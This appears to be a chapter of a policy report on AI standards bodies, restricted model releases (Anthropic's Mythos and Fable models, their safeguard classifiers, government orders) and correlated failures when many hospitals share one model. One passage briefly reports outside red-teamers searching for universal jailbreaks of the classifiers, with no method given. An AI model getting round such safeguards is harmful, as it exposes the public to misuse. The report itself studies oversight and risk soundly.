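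McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000, and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, for $75,000. ASME refused to settle because it had not authorised what its volunteers did. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court still held ASME liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe they spoke for it. Three of the nine justices dissented. Hoke puts the judgment against ASME at $4.5 million and says that ASME and similar bodies have since tightened their procedures for interpreting standards.

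A standards body for medical AI will often have to decide whether a new method meets an existing standard. For example, a committee may have written its standard with one company's model in mind before a competitor's model finds tumours by a new method. If a hospital asks whether the new model meets the standard, the person best qualified to answer may work for the company that owns the older one.

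Despite these cases, judges nearly always approve a reasonable process and defer to the experts who run it, according to Hovenkamp (2026) in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*. To win in court, a company that fails to get approval generally has to show that the standards body discriminated against it, or that the whole process was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. A small AI company shut out by a committee that followed fair procedures would therefore probably lose, even if the committee had made a technical mistake. Hovenkamp recommends private standards bodies for AI because legislation is slow and has to satisfy too many interest groups. (The section on competition law discusses these bodies as a lawful way for rivals to cooperate.)

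### From Mobileye's formula to IEEE 2846

Self-driving cars provide an example of a company's safety method leading to a formal AI standard. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It turns rules of good driving into formulas. One of them gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

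Here *v* is the speed of the self-driving car and *w* is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at a rate *B*. The self-driving car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, might accelerate at a rate *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

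Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is one second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 48.4 − 25 = 44.4 metres. If we assume that the car in front can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the distance falls to about 36 metres. Choosing a more optimistic value for *B* therefore lets the car behind drive about 8 metres closer under the same formula.

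After buying Mobileye, Intel offered the company's safety model as a starting point for an industry standard. An Intel engineer, Jack Weast, chaired the IEEE working group, which also included competitors such as Waymo. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, came out in 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that any such model must consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set values for them or require Mobileye's model.

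Mobileye clearly influenced how the standard frames the problem, but competitors can comply using their own models, which is very different from what SawStop's critics feared. However, a standard without numbers does not set a level of safety. Two companies could follow it and keep very different distances from the car in front, so a regulator or court still has to decide which numbers are acceptable. A regulator or court without its own data may well adopt the leading company's numbers.

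### The committee behind the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and relies on technical standards to fill in the details. The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does most of the writing. Companies do not have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, the law presumes that a system that follows it meets the Act's matching requirements. Most companies will probably prefer following the standard to proving compliance in their own way.

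Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee in January 2025. It found that 55% of the 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Several members came from large American companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

These numbers show that industry has a strong voice, but not that any one company controls the committee. Companies with different products often disagree, and a standard written without engineers would probably be bad. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so the number of experts from a company is only a rough guide to its influence. It matters more who writes the first draft and who can afford to attend meetings for several years. A large AI company can pay somebody to do this full time, while a hospital or a patients' group usually cannot.

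The balance could be much worse for a specialised product. If only one firm makes a certain kind of diagnostic model, its employees may be the only people who know how the model fails. A standards body could still let the firm's engineers explain the technology but leave the vote on the acceptable miss rate to hospitals, independent researchers and patients' groups.

### Company frameworks in law

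Some recent laws require AI companies to write the rules themselves instead of leaving them to a committee. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies its strictest duties to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation.

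This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still decides what to promise. The Act lists subjects the framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, though it does not set those thresholds. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a major change. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its commitment to pause development, but it would have had to explain the decision.

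The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it must assess certain risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control over a model, and define in advance how much risk is acceptable. Here too, each company proposes its own limit, although the EU's AI Office can question it.

Laws of this kind have advantages. Regulators often know less than developers about the newest models, and a fixed rule could soon be out of date. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies' promises, provided the market has more than one company. However, these laws might encourage vague promises, because a company that promises a specific test every month is easier to punish than one that promises "appropriate" testing.

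A million-dollar penalty could be serious for a small medical-software firm, but it is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to California's strictest duties. That company might lose more from damage to its reputation, or from a lawsuit that cites the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

### What to check in a standard

An assessor can begin by asking whether a product that uses a second method can meet the standard and be sold legally. An independent laboratory could test a competitor's product against the standard, and a patent lawyer could check whether the competitor may sell it. Both checks are needed, since Bosch's saw would have passed the first and failed the second. The laboratory test should not depend on one firm's design. The Consumer Product Safety Commission allowed different probes for saws because a probe that only imitates the electrical properties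 of skin might not trigger a system that detects a hand in some other way.

The assessor needs a list of who voted that shows who employs each member, who pays for their time and, for consultants, who their clients are. A sudden rise in membership before an important vote is a warning sign. So is a private ruling on a competitor's product, especially if nobody will say who requested or drafted it. It is not enough that everyone followed the committee's procedures, because the steel companies did too.

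The assessor should also ask who holds the test data. In the saw case, much of the evidence came from the two sides. The Commission took its lowest estimate of the extra cost of making a small saw, $193, from SawStop, and its highest, $651, from the Power Tool Institute. It also cited SawStop's records of more than 7,000 activations of the brake without a severe injury. The Commission could check some of these claims because it bought saws, ran its own tests, and had injury figures from hospitals across the country.

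A buyer of the diagnostic model should try to get the same kind of independent evidence. If the standard allows the model to miss 2% of tumours, and only the owner can match its results with patients' later diagnoses, nobody else can tell whether it misses 2% or 4%. The 100 hospitals already hold those diagnoses. They could agree to keep the model's original results too and let an independent laboratory calculate the miss rate.

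## Judging one firm's decisions about release and access

Even if an independent laboratory confirmed the miss rate, the owner of the diagnostic model would still decide when to release a new version, which hospitals got it first and what they could use it for. Safety standards rarely cover those decisions, and a firm with a lead over its rivals can often make them alone. In 2026 Anthropic had to make several such decisions about its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them.

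### What a lead allows

Suppose the diagnostic firm trains a new version of its model that finds more tumours but is also good at breaking into hospital computers. The firm can release the model or hold it back, and choose who gets it. It can add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests about hacking, and write terms of use that forbid certain purposes. Later it can withdraw the model from some or all customers.

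Each of these choices matters less as rivals catch up. Once another firm sells an equally capable model, holding the first one back no longer keeps the ability from anyone. A hospital that the first firm left out can buy from the rival, and so can a hacker who keeps running into the filter. Customers who dislike the terms can look for looser ones, and customers who lose access can replace it. (If the rival publishes its model's weights, nobody can withdraw that model at all.)

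The value of a firm's lead over its rivals depends on how people use it. Suppose 100 hospitals use record software with the same flaw, technicians can repair ten hospitals a month, and rivals need six months to build a model that can find the flaw. If the firm tells the technicians immediately, they can repair 60 hospitals in that time. If it spends the first three months deciding whom to tell, they can repair only 30. If it holds the model back and tells nobody, it only postpones the attacks by six months.

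### The first Mythos release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, under a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that the restriction was justified.

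By June about 50 organisations had access and had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

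Starting with such organisations makes sense, because one repair by Microsoft protects far more people than one repair by a hospital. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and only about 200 organisations had them. A hospital that had written its own scheduling software would have had little chance of getting access. Anthropic consulted its existing partners and the US government about the expansion, but its announcement mentions no way for anyone it turned down to appeal.

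Some of the first partners also had business ties to Anthropic. Amazon and Google's parent company had invested in it. Early access to Mythos may also have given security companies an advantage over competitors without it. None of this shows favouritism, since these companies run or protect software that much of the world uses. However, a firm that chooses its own partners will find it hard to prove that it chose them impartially.

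Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Many partners were also using the model to write repairs, and Anthropic planned to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. But its June announcement did not include the number of flaws repaired, which would measure what the restriction achieved much better than the 10,000 found.

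Anthropic's lead turned out to be short. In June, it expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. On 1 September, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The threshold is OpenAI's own, so this doesn't prove that Astra was as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, so it did not immediately undo Anthropic's caution.

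Open-weight developers might not be so careful. If they are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, as Barry estimated, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview in October or November. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

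### One model under two names

In June Anthropic began selling one underlying model as two products. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which came with classifiers. These are separate AI systems that check for requests about subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it and the user is told. Claude Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity classifiers switched off, and only approved organisations could use it.

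According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to the weaker model. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, and found none. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. By 9 June it had released Fable 5 and described its safeguards as robust enough. An outsider could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or the company had relaxed its requirements. The last tests might have just finished, or Anthropic might have decided to accept more false alarms, since it admitted that the classifiers blocked some harmless requests.

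Fable also has a classifier to detect distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic's reason is that somebody could release the copy without safeguards. But the classifier also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors, and the company would probably want one for that reason alone.

The prices are more reassuring. A sole owner can earn more by making safety an optional extra, but anyone could buy the version with safeguards, and in June Anthropic charged approved users the same price for the unrestricted model. It could still gain from having those users as customers.

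Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Security teams and life-science researchers can now apply for fewer restrictions through verification programmes, as described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This is fairer than waiting for an invitation, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies. By default, customers must also let Anthropic keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. A hospital that sends patients' records to a model might have good reasons to object, but it would have to accept such a term if no other supplier would do. (Anthropic exempts some customers while it prepares a system that does the monitoring inside the customer's own storage.)

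### An order to withdraw

A firm may also lose control of the decision. On 12 June, within days of the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to its statement as quoted in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

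The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and warns companies that they may need to check the nationality of their AI users. Anthropic later restored access. Its other models had kept working during the suspension, but a customer using Fable, such as a hospital, could carry on only if it had also tested its software with one of them.

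The order was aimed at foreigners but also affected American customers. A buyer's risk of losing access therefore depends on the supplier, the supplier's government, and whether the supplier can cut off one group of users without cutting off the rest.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

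In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years ahead of schedule.

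Accounts differ on what the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had asked the companies to do. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes a request to pause, but adds that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

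The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not prevent adversaries from making them too. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. But the joint statement supports her point, because two laboratories had already found weaknesses independently, though they did not say whether these were the same ones.

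There is also a case for a pause, because an adversary cannot steal research that has not been done. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. The value of a pause therefore depends on whether an adversary is more likely to steal the discovery or to make it independently. If the companies can guard their findings well, they gain little by pausing and lose the chance to warn people early.

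Matthew Green, another cryptographer, responded to July's findings much as Goldwasser did. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that this was an ideal time for AI to become good at testing cryptography, because the world was already replacing older methods. Weaknesses found now can still influence which replacements people choose.

Keeping the details secret also has a drawback. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government will not identify the weak encryption and that the experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. Hospitals know that they should move to post-quantum encryption but have little information about which systems to move first. They also have to take the word of the companies and the government that the threat is not immediate. If there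 had been only one discoverer, hospitals would have had even less information.

VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, an assessor cannot assume that a delayed release was the firm's own decision. A secret review may catch dangers, but outsiders cannot check whether it treats companies equally.

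### The Defense Department's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then disagreed over how the Department could use Claude. According to the court's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

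In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Department to allow any lawful use in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Claude in defence work (Huamani, 2026,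 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A month later Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

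In September, the majority held that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing certain national security functions. The supplier of a closed model can make such changes. The diagnostic firm can repair its model in all 100 hospitals on the same night, but it could just as easily stop the model from doing something the hospitals rely on. An army that depends on a model has good reason to worry about this, even if it trusts the supplier's present managers.

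The Department can also argue that elected governments and courts should decide how to defend the country, and that voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. The best argument for Anthropic's limits is that the law may not have caught up with the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI could analyse widely available information on a huge scale and infer the most private details of people's lives, a capability that existing civil liberties law did not anticipate. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow surveillance that legislators never considered.

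A supplier's limits are easier to accept when the customer can go elsewhere. The Defense Department could turn to other AI developers, so Anthropic's refusal withheld one product and left the government to set its own policy. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the same refusal would have been close to a veto. It is also easier to accept the government responding by buying from another company. Its response is more worrying when it affects what contractors may use, or punishes a company for criticism, as the California judge found.

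Neither the supplier's terms nor the department's are a good permanent solution for a technology with one owner. A legislature could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A supplier would then have less reason to write its own limits, and a department could not remove the legal ones by changing a contract. Until a legislature acts, a supplier's limits may be the only ones.

### The value of one careful owner

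Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each firm that has such a model has an 80% chance of holding it back. With one firm, the public is safe 80% of the time. With five firms deciding independently, all five hold back only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). This is the strongest case for a sole owner, because one careless firm among five is enough to make the ability available.

The calculation reverses when the model ought to be available. Suppose it finds tumours that nothing else can find, and each firm has a 20% chance of wrongly withholding it. The chance that patients go without it is 20% with one firm, but 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, with five firms that decide independently. A sole owner therefore makes a reckless release less likely and an unjustified refusal more likely, and which matters more depends on the product. In practice, firms do not decide independently, and OpenAI's restrictions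 on Astra may partly reflect Anthropic's example.

The Mythos models have abilities that help both attackers and defenders, so releasing them and restricting them can both do harm. Selling one version with safeguards and another to approved users is an attempt to avoid both harms. This approach works only if the classifiers stop attackers and the approval process does not keep out too many defenders.

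A sole owner's caution may also have commercial motives. InfoQ (2026) reports that some commenters suspected the first restriction was marketing and recalled that OpenAI had once announced GPT-2 but withheld it over safety concerns. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its capabilities. Anthropic also had reason to impress investors, since it first sold shares to the public in November, an occasion shown in a photograph in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026). A shortage of computing power could also make a restricted release convenient. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it openly limited subscribers' access because it was unsure it could meet demand.

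But the danger was real. The first partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, and Anthropic gave up sales by keeping the model from everyone else. The commercial and safety explanations can both be true, so examining the terms of a restriction is more useful than guessing at the company's motives.

### Questions to ask about a decision

An assessor can first ask what would end the restriction. "When it is safe" is too vague, because the firm can interpret it however it likes. A better condition is that the maintainers of the most important software have repaired a stated share of the known flaws, or that outside testers have failed to defeat the safeguards in a fixed number of hours. The firm should also say what it will do if a rival releases a similar model first, since the restriction will then have lost most of its value.

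The firm could publish its rules for access before anyone applies, and later report how many applicants it accepted and refused, and why. Applicants also need someone outside the firm to appeal to. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models after independent testing, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A hospital refused access by a sole owner would want the same protection from that owner.

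Evidence of the danger also matters. A firm cannot safely publish a working attack, but it can show one to a government institute and a few independent experts and let them say publicly whether they agree about the danger. The assessor should check that these experts can disagree without losing access to the model.

The 100 hospitals could use their contracts to require six months' notice before the owner withdraws a version for commercial reasons, and immediate notice of any change to what the model will refuse to do. For emergencies and government orders, when no notice is possible, they should keep an older version or another firm's model connected. They should test this backup on real scans a few times a year, because a replacement that nobody has used since the contract was signed may not work when they need it.

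## Testing for failures that hit every user at once

Hospitals that share a diagnostic model also share its faults. Even if sharing leaves the average number of accidents unchanged, it changes their pattern.

If each of the 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of a serious system failure each year, we should expect one failure a year, whether the hospitals use separate systems or the same one. The table compares three cases. In the last, there is a 0.1% chance each year of a fault that hits every hospital, and each hospital's own faults make up the rest of its 1% risk.

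| | Separate systems | One shared cause | Mostly separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99% | 40% |
| Chance that ten or more hospitals fail | Below 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% | 0.1% |

In the last case, the correlation between any two hospitals' failures is 0.1, on a scale where 1 means they always fail together. Somebody who compared hospitals in pairs might think they fail almost independently, and would miss the 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them will fail at once. A good safety record is also weaker evidence of safety when hospitals share a system. If one shared cause has a 1% chance of occurring each year, there is still a 90% chance of ten years without a failure, so a clean decade is weak evidence that the annual risk is below 1%.

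Simultaneous failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones because they use up spare capacity. Suppose the region has enough spare radiologists to cover five hospitals. With separate systems, the expected number of hospitals left without cover is about 0.0006 a year, even if all of a year's failures happen in the same week. With one shared cause, it is 0.95, about 1,500 times as high. Damages from simultaneous failures are also more likely to exceed what the owner can pay.

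On the other hand, sharing a model makes its faults easier to find and repair. Suppose a fault causes one recognisable mistake per hospital every ten years, and engineers need three reports to see the pattern. One hospital alone would take 30 years on average to collect them, but 100 hospitals that pool their reports would take less than four months. The owner could then correct the model everywhere at once. If this halved each hospital's risk, there would be an average of one hospital failure every two years instead of one a year, but still a 0.5% chance each year that all 100 hospitals fail together. An assessor has to decide whether the lower average is worth that risk, which depends mostly on the spare capacity.

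### Windows and CrowdStrike

Computer security specialists Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk, because a single attack could disrupt most of the world's computers. "The goal must be to break the monoculture," they wrote, as quoted in *The Cost of Principle* (2003). Monoculture is a farming term for growing one crop everywhere, so that one disease can destroy the whole harvest. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the report called on governments to treat competition policy and security policy as connected. Geer's employer, the security consultancy @stake, fired him, saying he had released the report without its approval.

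The report argued its case without measuring how much harm the monoculture had caused. One critic, quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, replied that any popular operating system attracts hackers and that Apple's computers had regular virus problems when they were more widely used. This is a good objection to blaming Microsoft in particular, but it supports the more general worry about monoculture, since attackers gain more from a flaw that many people share.

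The best-known failure of this kind was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

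CrowdStrike had strong competitors, so the concentration index for security software would have shown little of the risk. The size of the disruption depended more on which organisations used the product and on CrowdStrike sending the update to all of them at about the same time. The case also shows that a common repair reaches everyone quickly only if the update system still works after the fault. The owner of the diagnostic model is better placed to repair a fault than CrowdStrike was, because it runs the model on its own servers and could restore the previous version there.

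### Common use without an owner

PHP, a programming language used by most of the world's websites, shows that a technology can create a shared risk even if nobody owns it. It is free software that anyone can use or change. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reported that nearly 70% of websites needed the update and that government sites in Europe and elsewhere had gone offline. At least one of the flaws was in every version of PHP from the past decade, according to the security company Wiz. Russia was especially exposed because PHP runs more than 90% of its sites. *Two critical PHP vulnerabilities threaten websites worldwide* (Meduza, 2026) explains the risks there.

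The damage in the first days was smaller than many people had feared. Attackers were already using the flaws, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation by 26 October. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. Either way, most of the web shared the flaws, and breaking up a company could not have prevented that.

The lack of an owner also seems to have delayed the repair. The PHP Foundation pays some of the language's developers, and its *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure". One of these developers found the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, but nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs, each with a drawback, such as breaking existing software. The team made decisions by consensus,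 few of its members knew that part of the code well enough, and work stalled and restarted for months. In August 2026 outside researchers showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and the repair became the Foundation's top priority.

A sole owner could have ended the argument by choosing one of the repairs. It would also have had the money to hire more people. PHP's security, by contrast, depends on "a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors", according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). But a sole owner might have postponed an expensive repair for a flaw that nobody knew how to exploit.

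A fix to shared software can also be inadequate for everyone who uses it. In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which was an incomplete fix from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

Common use and common ownership therefore need separate checks. If the ten hospital vendors each ran their own copy of the same free model, no firm would control the supply, but one flaw could still affect all 100 hospitals. A sole owner, by contrast, can make its product more varied. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to make it harder for one virus to spread, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The owner of the diagnostic model could similarly train two models on different data and divide the hospitals between them.

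### Sharing a model that works as intended

A shared model can do harm even when it doesn't fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and the second takes its favourite among those left. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet they would hire better people on average if both did their own ranking.

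This happens because a second, independent ranking can correct mistakes in the first. If the algorithm wrongly puts a weak candidate second, and both firms use it, the second firm hires that candidate. A firm that did its own ranking would have another chance to notice the weakness. A sufficiently accurate shared algorithm still beats two independent rankings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and concluded that a shared algorithm did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but left other models of the problem open.

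Hospitals do not compete for a fixed set of diagnoses, so the hiring result does not apply to them directly. The point about a second look still applies, because a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital gains much less if both hospitals rely on the same model.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A model from another company gives a useful second opinion only if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, so the two best models may be poorly suited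 to checking each other.

Looking only at how often pairs of models agree can also lead to underestimating how often all models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), although a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.1%. Chen explains the difference with a statistical model in which every language model fails on certain problems, similar to the last column of the hospital table. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong.

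Chen tested models on a set of multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, every model failed on the same ten. Finding a tumour in a scan is more like answering without options, so a supplier's multiple-choice results would be poor evidence that its model fails independently of another model.

Correlations also vary a lot between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of one Claude and one Gemini model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used different tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. An assessor who knows only who supplies two models therefore has little evidence of how independent the models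 will be on hospital scans.

If correlations are high, adding more models soon stops helping. For *n* models whose errors have a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent models is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between small models' errors when they made rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 models are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models would never raise that figure above 1.7.

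A second model can still catch many mistakes. If two models miss fractions *p* and *q* of tumours, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the fraction that both miss is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of language models that judge whether statements are true. It found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Suppose two diagnostic models each miss 200 of 10,000 tumours. Both would miss 4 of the same tumours if their errors were independent, 55 at a correlation of 0.26, and 75 at 0.36. In all three cases, each model would find most of the tumours that the other misses.

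The formula also shows that a different model is not always a better partner. If the model from another family misses 4% of tumours instead of 2%, the pair misses 79 even at the lower correlation, slightly more than two similar models that each miss 2%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern. Pairing models from different families only reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, and the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another method of reading the models' judgements.

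Choosing models by how differently they behave may work better than choosing by company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how different 38 models were by how well a program could compress their answers together. Groups of five models chosen to differ by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups chosen at random. The gain is modest, but the test needs only the models' answers to ordinary questions, so a hospital could run it without the suppliers' help.

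Voting can lower accuracy, because several weaker models can outvote the best one. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on a hard set of questions and 2 on an easier one. The gap between models can be large in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly and the worst 57.7%. Instead of voting, hospitals could use their best model routinely and have a radiologist look again whenever a second model disagrees.

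### What an assessor can require

The first requirement is a fallback that all the hospitals can use at once. Testing it one hospital at a time, as their contracts might require, would not show whether the backup supplier has enough computing power for all 100 on the same morning. If the fallback is a radiologist, the same person may appear in several hospitals' emergency plans. An assessor should compare the plans, add up the demand, and run at least one exercise involving many hospitals. The backup should also not depend on the same cloud service or patient-record system as the main model.

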